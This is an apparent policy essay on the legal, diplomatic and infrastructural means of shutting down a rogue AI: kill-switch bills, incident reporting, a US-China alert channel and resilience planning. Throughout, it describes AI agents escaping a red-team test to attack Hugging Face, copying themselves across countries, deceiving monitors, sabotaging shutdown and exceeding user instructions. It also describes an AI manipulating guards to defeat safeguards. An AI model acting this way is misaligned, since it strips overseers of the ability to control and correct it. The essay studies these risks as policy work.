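The US government already has some ways to stop an AI company's work. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. But Colgan and colleagues found no quick, lawful way for officials to cut power to a data centre. Supporters of new legislation, quoted by Ted Lieu's office, argue that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut those models down.

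The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would address both problems. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would also allow the secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to order a company to do any of these things.

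A system would fall under the bill if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company would have to offer it to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. Four kinds of event would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
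- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and determine that an incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where feasible and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check its compliance. Preserving the weights is useful because the RAND players wanted to be able to capture and study a rogue model.

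The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order. If it earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, it would lose more revenue by switching the model off than it would pay in fines. The fine alone may therefore be too small to deter the largest developers, though they might still obey because the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order.

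The fourth kind of incident is very broad. When OpenAI's agent Operator bought goods after its user had only asked for their prices, it arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over such a mistake, but the secretary would decide what was proportionate.

The bill is also too narrow. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where people deliberately look for a system's flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began inside such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they broke into another company, because the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define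 "other structured testing", and nobody should have to settle that argument during an emergency. CISA could not fix the problem itself, because the bill would let it revise the definitions of a covered company and a covered system but not the definition of an incident. The published draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI and Hugging Face knew whose agents were responsible, which may explain the gap.

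The orders would also bind only companies that meet the bill's tests. They would do little against a copy running on stolen or rented machines, because the secretary could not use this power to direct the building's owner or the network carrier. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, a medium-sized firm runs the dangerous agent on rented equipment. The firm would probably earn too little from the agent to be covered, and the original developer could not stop the agent.

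### Weaker proposals

The other American measures of September 2026 would give officials much less power.

| Measure | Who could order what | Trigger | Review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary could order a company to restrict or shut down a system | An incident that has already occurred | Reconsideration by the secretary, and a federal appeals court | With the House Homeland Security Committee |
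| Stop Rogue AI Act | No shutdown orders; a federal agency would write standards | None | No order to review | Introduced in the House on 9 September |
| AI Emergency Button Acts | In the Senate version, the company would operate its own switch | The system becomes uncontrollable | No government order to review | One senator blocked fast passage on 16 September; House bill introduced on 24 September |
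| Governor Newsom's order | No shutdown orders; experts would study the idea | None yet | No order to review | Signed on 18 September |

The Stop Rogue AI Act is mainly about detection. According to Josh Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for listing every agent on a network, verifying who built and runs it, monitoring it and revoking its access. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into the agents they buy and use, but the standards would be voluntary for other organisations. Such an inventory would have helped the RAND players more than another legal power, if companies had kept it up to date.

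Many organisations are not ready to shut down even their own AI agents. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it benefits from a worrying figure, but the result fits the confusion at OpenAI in July.

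Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy would let the company decide whether to use it. He tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligence. Kennedy refused, saying another study could mean more delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr. later introduced a House bill with the same name.

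California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has moved towards the idea of an AI kill switch. He vetoed a state bill requiring kill switches nearly two years before his order of 18 September (The Indian Express, 2026). The order sets up an expert panel to draft a guide to AI safety. The panel must consider a kill switch for advanced systems, but it has no power to stop anything itself.

None of the federal bills had become law by early December. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends, and he will join the House Democratic leadership in January, when the Democrats take control of both chambers. Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both figures are well short of the two-thirds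 needed to override a veto, so any such law would need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest as an opening for legislation, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

### Duties to report

A government needs to know about a system before it can order a shutdown. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

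SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is doubtful whether OpenAI would have had to report it. The law also gives the emergency office no power to shut a model down.

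The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan U.S. House bill on oversight of advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas that include incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of its sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would leave more protective state laws in force. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed.

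The EU has gone further by combining reporting with a power to act. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice that many of them follow sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and longer for other harms. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can examine a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

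A fine of 3% of turnover may deter a large company more than the fines in the American bill. But the Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market is better suited to a product with a dangerous flaw than to an agent loose on a network, because withdrawal does not stop every copy.

The length of the reporting deadline also matters. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline counted from that date would have expired on 4 August, after OpenAI had shut down the last copy. A five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, while the search was still going on. Fifteen days is enough for a careful account of what went wrong, but a government that hopes to help during the incident needs a short first notice within hours, even if parts of it turn out to be mistaken.

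### Britain and China

The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, as Hale reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). The headline's argument is that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. A British switch could not stop a model running in Virginia, so this is a fair objection to relying on one. It is a weaker objection to having one, because copies might also run in British data centres, and a British official could have them disconnected without waiting for the US government.

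Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. They could probably use these to close a data centre during an AI catastrophe. The regulations must be urgently needed. They lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The Act was written for emergencies in general, so it contains no guidance on how to recognise a rogue AI or which companies to call.

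China has a general framework for emergencies too, known as "One Plan, Three Systems", built after the 2003 SARS epidemic. The plan sets out how to respond to a type of emergency, and the three systems are the institutions in charge, their procedures and the laws that give them authority. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI among the risks it covers. To prepare properly for a loss of control over AI within this framework, China would need a dedicated plan, a lead agency, procedures for warnings and shutdowns, and a legal basis for each. The framework's advantage is that it treats these as parts of one task, whereas most of the American bills deal with only one. Its main drawback is that Chinese courts and legislators are much less able than American ones to restrain an official who misuses emergency powers.

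### Plans without powers

Proposals for AI emergency planning came before the kill-switch bills. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three kinds of threat: an AI system escaping control, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and someone using a public model to develop biological weapons. The researchers borrowed from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing when they will come or exactly what form they will take.

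The US government has adopted only part of this approach. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI systems to CISA's instructions for handling cyber incidents, which would help with an ordinary breach. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Most of the binding rules adopted so far concern reporting, and most are in California and the EU.

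Smith and colleagues expect US policy on very advanced AI to develop mainly through crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. This has been roughly true in 2026, when most of the bills followed the attack on Hugging Face. A law written in the days after a disaster is likely to be broad and hard to repeal, which is a reason to draft emergency powers before they are needed.

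### Keeping the power from being abused

Anyone who can shut down a leading AI system can also ruin the company that sells it. A president might use a shutdown order to punish a company that criticised him, or to remove a news or messaging service built on its model just before an election. The suspension in June showed that a company may receive little explanation.

A narrow trigger is one protection. The Kill Switch Act's threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million of damage is fairly narrow, but it defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that a determined secretary could usually find one. Requiring a catastrophe first would solve this but would be too dangerous, because officials would have to wait while a system spread. As with alarms, stronger measures should require stronger evidence, so a credible warning might justify restricting a system for two days but not switching it off for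 a month. The bill calls for CISA to consider graduated measures when it decides what companies must be able to do, but does not set a standard of proof for each one.

The bill sets no time limit on the secretary's order, which stays in force until the secretary withdraws it or a court overturns it. The company therefore has to act to get it lifted. If orders expired after, say, 14 days, the government would have to justify each renewal. If a rogue system tried to wait out the deadline, officials could renew the order as long as they could still show a danger.

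The bill's strongest protection is court review. The appeals court is independent of the secretary, and nothing in the bill stops it from suspending an order while it considers the case. However, the court has no deadline to rule, and a small company could lose its customers before winning its case. The first appeal offers less protection because it goes to the official who issued the order.

Under the bill, CISA would verify that a company had obeyed an order, but no independent tester would have to examine whether the system had been dangerous or was safe to restart. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack, so a similar team could probably study the preserved weights and records and give a first opinion before a 14-day order expired. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits, which might fill this gap if Congress connected it to the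 shutdown power. The shutdown bill also exempts the information companies submit from freedom of information laws, and it sets no deadline for the secretary's report to Congress. Some secrecy is reasonable because the details could help attackers, but it would make a politically motivated order harder to expose.

Kennedy's approach avoids most of these dangers by leaving the switch with the company. But it relies on the company to act against its own commercial interest, and OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June even though stopping it would not have lost them any customers.

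The risk of abuse would remain even if no emergency power were created. Officials without a suitable law will use whatever law is at hand, as they did with export controls in June, and its safeguards will have been written for something else. A specific power with an expiry date and outside review would probably restrain a government more than the present arrangement does. The Kill Switch Act would need both of these additions, and a tighter definition of loss of control, before it could do the same.

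## Coordination between states in an AI emergency

A government can order a shutdown only where its own law applies, but a rogue AI may be running in several countries at once. In Palisade Research's experiment, a chain of copies passed through four countries in under three hours. If American officials removed the AI from every data centre in the United States while copies survived in India, those copies could return through any unpatched vulnerability.

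Unilateral action abroad is also dangerous. If American software broke into Chinese data centres to hunt for a rogue system, Chinese defenders would see an American cyberattack. If China cut undersea cables to slow the system's spread, Taiwan might take it for the start of a blockade. An explanation sent afterwards might arrive too late or be disbelieved.

### What states would have to do together

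Coordination would start with a warning from whichever government first learned of an escape. Governments would then need to work out the cause together, because each would probably hold only part of the evidence. Two governments could compare their findings, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July, if they let their investigators speak to each other.

States in an AI emergency have to hold back from retaliation until they know the cause, since each may be the victim of a system that nobody controls. They would also have to carry out any shutdown at the same time. If one country acts on Monday and another on Thursday, the system has three days to move its copies. Countries with few specialists would need to borrow some from elsewhere. A little informal help already crosses borders, as when Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the July attack.

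A joint shutdown requires much more trust between governments than a warning does. A government can give a warning by sending one message, but to join a shutdown it must switch off its own data centres, relying on a rival's assurance that it is doing the same. Agreements on warning are therefore likely to come first, and the best existing precedents are warning agreements.

### The nuclear accident convention

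A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not publicly admit the accident until 28 April, more than two days later, after workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden had set off radiation alarms.

Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It covers accidents that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The country responsible must immediately notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then pass on further details, including the "assumed or established" cause. Each member names a contact point in advance. A companion convention covers requests for help.

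Much of this would suit an AI emergency. A short, fixed list of facts is quicker to send than a report that officials have to negotiate, and the word "assumed" lets a government report a cause before it is sure of it.

Unlike radioactive fallout, however, a copy of a model's weights on a foreign server does not expose an accident that a government would rather hide. Even fallout does not always make a government admit an accident. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, and an international group of scientists later traced it to the southern Urals. Russia, a party to the convention, denied any accident, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to report one.

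Governments also license nuclear reactors and know where they are, whereas an AI company will often learn of an incident long before its government does. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Washington could warn another country of such a breach only if the company had told it first. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, therefore thinks that the United States and China would each need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

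The convention lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and governments would probably want a similar exception for military AI. That would be a serious gap, since a military system might be especially dangerous if it escaped.

The most awkward difference between an AI emergency and a reactor accident is that a warning about an AI can give a rival something valuable. News of a reactor accident seldom helps a rival build a better reactor. But if a leading American model copied itself to Chinese servers, telling Beijing where to look would give it the model's weights. China would have a reason to keep a copy, and American officials would know that when deciding whether to warn it.

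### Hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. An agreement they signed in 1971 is a closer model for AI. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could risk nuclear war. A government can report an unexplained incident without accepting blame or knowing who is responsible, and it probably would not know who is responsible early in an AI emergency.

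A hotline is useless if nobody answers, and the Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call in February 2023 after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Disputes can also halt regular talks. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* describes meetings under a 1998 agreement meant to prevent accidents between the two countries' ships and aircraft. They stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024. An AI channel would need some protection from such disputes, because each side would be quickest to blame the other for a cyberattack during a crisis over Taiwan.

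The channel would also need technical protection. A rogue system might forge a warning or block a real one, so the channel should run on equipment separate from ordinary networks and let each side confirm who is speaking.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements, which announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American statement and "in November" in the Chinese one. The statements also use different names for the technology, with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, in the American version and AI in the Chinese.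 The difference in names is harmless for now, but a working channel would need a shared definition of an incident.

The AI dialogue between China and the US is part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue, and China's commerce ministry counts an exchange during the September talks as the dialogue's first session. Both men are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly. But a tariff dispute could stall the dialogue, and neither man runs an agency that defends computer networks.

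Few details of the channel are public. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he has also said the talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents. But a week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

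The specialists VOA interviewed described different triggers for an alert. Triolo suggested that one might follow whenever an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

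Triolo's trigger is better for a first notice because the system may have spread widely by the time a hospital has closed. This trigger would produce many alerts about minor break-ins, but technical staff could handle most of them, leaving leaders free to deal with incidents like Sisson's.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention the channel. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of that round or announced that the channel was working.

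### Two states that see the same attack

Suppose a rogue AI launches the same cyberattack on two rival states. Each holds half the evidence and must decide whether to share it before knowing what the other will do. If neither shares, the attack costs each state $100 billion. If only one shares, it costs each $90 billion, because half the evidence helps only a little. If both share, it costs each $20 billion. Sharing also costs a state $30 billion, because it reveals weak points in that state's defences and some of its spying methods.

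| One state's total loss, in billions of dollars | The other state shares | The other state withholds |
|---|---|---|
| It shares | 50 | 120 |
| It withholds | 90 | 100 |

A state does better by sharing if the other shares too (50 rather than 90, where lower is better), and by withholding if the other withholds (100 rather than 120). With these figures, sharing is the rational choice if the other state is more than one-third likely to share.

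Suspicion can easily push the chance below that. Suppose each state thinks there is a 70% chance that the other launched the attack and would share nothing useful, and that an innocent rival would share 60% of the time. Each then puts its chance of getting anything useful back at 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. Both states withhold, and each loses $100 billion, although both are innocent and could have limited their losses to $50 billion each by sharing.

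A prior agreement could make an innocent rival more likely to share, perhaps 95% of the time, but the overall chance of the rival sharing would still be only 28.5%, which is too low. An agreement could also reduce the cost of sharing, perhaps from $30 billion to $5 billion, by asking only for a short technical notice with details such as the times of the attack and the addresses of the machines involved. Provided the notice still contained the useful evidence, a state would then lose less by sharing, both if the other state shared ($25 billion instead of $90 billion) and if it didn't ($95 billion instead of $100 billion).

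At the other extreme, if sharing cost more than $70 billion, a state would do better to withhold even if it were certain its rival would share. Disclosing the location of a leading model's weights might well cost that much, and a promise to share would then be hard to rely on.

The figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that a guilty rival would use what it learned to improve its attack, which is another reason to keep the first notice short. Even so, an agreement that specifies what the first message contains is probably more useful than a broad promise to cooperate. The two governments could also practise on small incidents, which would give each some evidence of how the other behaves before a large one.

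### Agreements among more than two countries

A channel between Washington and Beijing would not directly help with copies in Ireland or Malaysia. A wider proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Its September 2024 statement from Venice calls for emergency preparedness agreements and an international body to bring together the authorities responsible for AI safety in each country.

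Under the proposal, states would adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure of information about models, and "tripwires", meaning agreed signs of danger that call for a response. Experts and safety authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans. The body might later set standards for checking countries' compliance, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The statement does not specify who would order a shutdown in several countries at once. Its proposals are more useful for the earlier stages, since a register of models and their developers would help a government identify whose system had escaped.

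The network of government AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, already connects some of the people who would be needed in an emergency. Its founding members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Their stated priorities were research, testing and shared guidance, and the network has no power to order a shutdown. Members could still help by examining a captured model or confirming another country's technical findings. Triolo suggests that existing safety institutes could also house the staff for the US-China channel.

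A broad treaty looks unlikely for now. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, while Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. A narrow duty to warn would require less agreement about who should govern AI.

### Whether rivals would cooperate

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the present relationship can support. He argues that China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. On 8 September, three US agencies had formally accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China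 called the accusation groundless. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* adds that the lack of private-sector involvement raises doubts about whether the alert system would be used effectively.

The Shenzhen meeting gave sceptics another example. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

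Yet rivals have often cooperated on a narrow danger while competing over almost everything else. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their hotline through the Cold War and both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Two days later the two countries' armed forces began three days of maritime safety talks in Shanghai. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* mentions that a working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month.

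Meetings of this kind require little of either government, so they are weak evidence that either would make a serious sacrifice at the other's request. Warnings can work with fairly little trust, because a government that receives a list of suspicious addresses can look for them in its own network logs, and a rival that sent false lists would soon lose its credibility. A joint shutdown requires more trust. Each side could see whether attacks from the other's territory had stopped, but not whether a dormant copy remained or whether the other government had kept the weights. The sceptics are probably right that the United States and China could not rely on each other to complete such a shutdown today, and inspections to make that possible would take far longer to arrange than a hotline.

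## Keeping society running, and recovering

A country that can manage for a week without networks or electricity has more ways to fight a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher divides resilience into two kinds. The first blocks the ways a rogue AI could gain too much power for anyone to dislodge it. The second limits the harm people do to themselves when they cut off networks or electricity to stop it.

Containing a rogue AI and keeping society running support each other. For example, Gruetzemacher wants people to be able to shut down any large power system quickly, using physical controls that no hacker can bypass. Restarting it would require two people to be present. Such controls would keep a rogue AI from holding the electricity supply for itself, but officials would hesitate to use them if hospitals could not keep running through the blackout.

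### Whether preparation makes leaders readier to act

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know the harm it causes will be manageable. Reducing that harm would therefore indirectly reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe.

Suppose, hypothetically, that shutting down a region's networks costs $400 billion and prevents $2 trillion of damage if the threat is real. The shutdown is worth ordering only if the threat has at least a 20% chance of being real. If backup systems reduce the cost to $100 billion, a 5% chance is enough.

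Now suppose ten warnings arrive over several years, each with a 10% chance of being real. The unprepared country ignores them all and can expect to lose $2 trillion. The prepared country responds to all ten, which costs $1 trillion but prevents the larger loss. However, about nine of its ten shutdowns would be unnecessary, and voters might not tolerate that many.

There is little evidence that real leaders behave this way. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, Smith and colleagues found that many players considered resilient infrastructure vital and wanted secure communications and backup systems. But they wanted these mainly to survive the AI's attack, and all four groups were already willing to shut down the machines most at risk. Even a shutdown that would cause little disruption may not happen, as OpenAI's failure to stop the ExploitGym test in June 2026 showed.

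The claim is still plausible for the most destructive measures. A president who orders a blackout will be blamed for the deaths it causes and may get no credit for a catastrophe that never happened. Preparations that reduced the number of deaths would make the order easier to give, provided the president knew about them and trusted them. A rehearsal in one city would probably build more trust than a written plan.

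Gruetzemacher limits the claim to measures that somebody has to authorise, since an automatic circuit breaker operates without waiting for approval. But preparation would help with automatic breakers too, because engineers could set them to trip earlier if a false alarm did less harm.

### Building on limits that intelligence cannot remove

Defenders trying to close a rogue AI's routes to power need safeguards that might hold against a system far more intelligent than they are. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose basing these on the limits of computation, information theory and physics. For instance, a superintelligence would still have finite computing power and could not extract information that a signal does not contain.

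Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow their method from security engineering. Engineers start with *primitives*, building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, and combine them into *protocols*, rules for using them. They add *practices* that keep the protocols usable, and write a *threat model*, an exact description of what the attacker can do. In the paper's example, an AI called AIvan tries to read a message between two people. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, the defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals, adopt encryption that should resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

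A one-time pad is a list of secret random digits that both sides hold in advance. Suppose a government needs to send a power station one digit, 1 for "shut down" or 0 for "keep running". Beforehand, officials toss a coin and give the station a sealed note that reads 1 for heads or 0 for tails. They later send the opposite of the digit they mean if the note reads 1, and the digit unchanged if it reads 0.

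An AI that intercepts a 1 learns nothing about the order. The 1 means "shut down" if the note is 0 and "keep running" if the note is 1, and the coin toss made both notes equally likely. More computing power would not help, because the answer is not in the signal. A longer message needs one toss for each digit, and no toss can be reused.

The pad only keeps the message secret. An AI that controlled the telephone line could flip the digit, even without being able to read it, and so turn an order to shut down into an order to keep running. The station would therefore also need a code that reveals tampering.

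The main objection is that people and supply chains remain open to attack. An AI could try to deceive, bribe or threaten whoever makes, carries or guards the pad. The station also buys equipment from outside, and a chip altered at the factory could leak the digits when a clerk typed them in. Human attackers have already got past physical isolation. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet, and it probably got in on a USB drive.

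Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that an AI cannot count on persuading people, and that trying could expose it. Suppose it approaches guards one at a time, 5% of them give in, and half of those who refuse report the approach. If the first report ends the attempt, the AI succeeds about 10% of the time. If nobody reported an approach, it could keep trying until someone gave in. Getting people to report odd requests may therefore matter as much as finding people who will refuse them. But a 10% chance of success is far too high for a power grid, which is why Vermeer and Heitzenrater also suggest requiring several people to authorise an action.

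They present the feasibility of such safeguards as a hypothesis to test, and aim to delay and expose an attacker, not to stop it with certainty. That seems realistic for a few vital systems, such as the controls of a power station. It is much less realistic for every factory, laboratory and vehicle an AI might use, since engineers would have to rebuild them all and keep their supply chains secure. Gruetzemacher also proposes that governments monitor bioengineering equipment, and warns against designing any of these defences with only human attackers in mind.

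### A week without networks or power

Losing one service does not always bring down the others. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a local failure becomes systemic only when one service depends on another and the available barriers fail to contain the effects. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed much of the internet infrastructure in downtown Manhattan, but *Modeling social resilience* (2023) notes that this caused only minor disruption and that global routing returned to normal within a few hours.

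That damage was limited to one district, and the rest of the network could take over. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) describes a wider failure during the 2008 ice storm in southern China. Power failures disrupted water, railways, medical care and supply chains, with direct losses of up to 156 billion yuan. Millions of people were stranded at railway stations, and 11 provinces had food shortages and rising prices.

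The table gives a rough idea of what a week-long shutdown might do. The details would vary a great deal between countries and seasons.

| Service | If networks fail but power stays on | If grid power fails too | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | Most calls and messages fail, but broadcast radio works | Mobile phone masts stop as their batteries run down | Battery radios, and a separate network for responders |
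| Hospitals | Staff lose shared records and online ordering | Generators run until their fuel is gone, and patients who use medical equipment at home are at risk | Paper records, fuel reserves and a list of those patients |
| Payments | Cards and transfers fail | Cash machines and electronic tills stop | Cash reserves, and rules that let shops sell on credit |
| Water | Staff may have to run pumps by hand | Pressure falls as tanks empty, and sewage may back up | Generators at pumping stations |
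| Food | Shops cannot reorder normally | Refrigerators and fuel pumps stop | Stocks close to where people live, and deliveries agreed in advance |

Each backup may rely on another service that has failed. A hospital with three days of generator fuel needs a delivery by the third day. For that delivery to happen, the depot must have power for its pumps, someone must be able to reach the driver, and the depot must be willing to supply fuel without electronic payment. A planner who checks only that the hospital has a generator will miss these dependencies.

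A network shutdown alone is therefore much easier to survive than a blackout, and a government could reasonably prepare for it first. Even so, Gruetzemacher thinks losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains or even cause them to collapse completely. He also worries about supplies of medicines, and of natural gas in cold countries during winter.

Gruetzemacher says food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. Much of this work comes from David Denkenberger, a co-founder of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, and his colleagues. A 2015 paper by Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce covers disasters that kill crops or block sunlight. A 2025 study by Florian Jehn, Denkenberger and others covers a situation closer to a shutdown, modeling how global shocks, including the loss of infrastructure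 to cyberattacks, would harm food trade. According to Gruetzemacher, the study shows how fragile food supply chains are, but no state has acted on this kind of research.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could produce enough food without outdoor crops, fish or foreign trade before its stocks ran out. Large reserves would give it more time to build alternatives, but the study assumes that the disaster leaves infrastructure undamaged. A week-long blackout could disrupt food distribution instead of production. The harvest would be unaffected, but grain might be in silos hundreds of miles from the people who needed it, so reserves would help only if trucks could move them or they were already nearby.

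A week is also an optimistic limit. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* describes an island that had less than 20% of its electricity back a month after a disaster. Responders hunting for dormant copies of a rogue AI might keep networks off for at least a month.

### Resilience as the main policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a number on the risk of an AI catastrophe, and for that reason they think resilience should be the main policy. People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree to fix insecure hospital software and maintain working backups. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of relying instead on restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because everyone would depend on those developers and a single leak could defeat the policy.

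In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) gives an economic argument for resilience. Drawing on Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, he expects "normal AI accidents" to become a regular cost of using AI. Countries that limit this cost could overtake those that adopted AI first. For example, if AI brings a country $100 billion a year in benefits and causes $90 billion of damage, reducing the damage by 5% raises the net gain from $10 billion to $14.5 billion.

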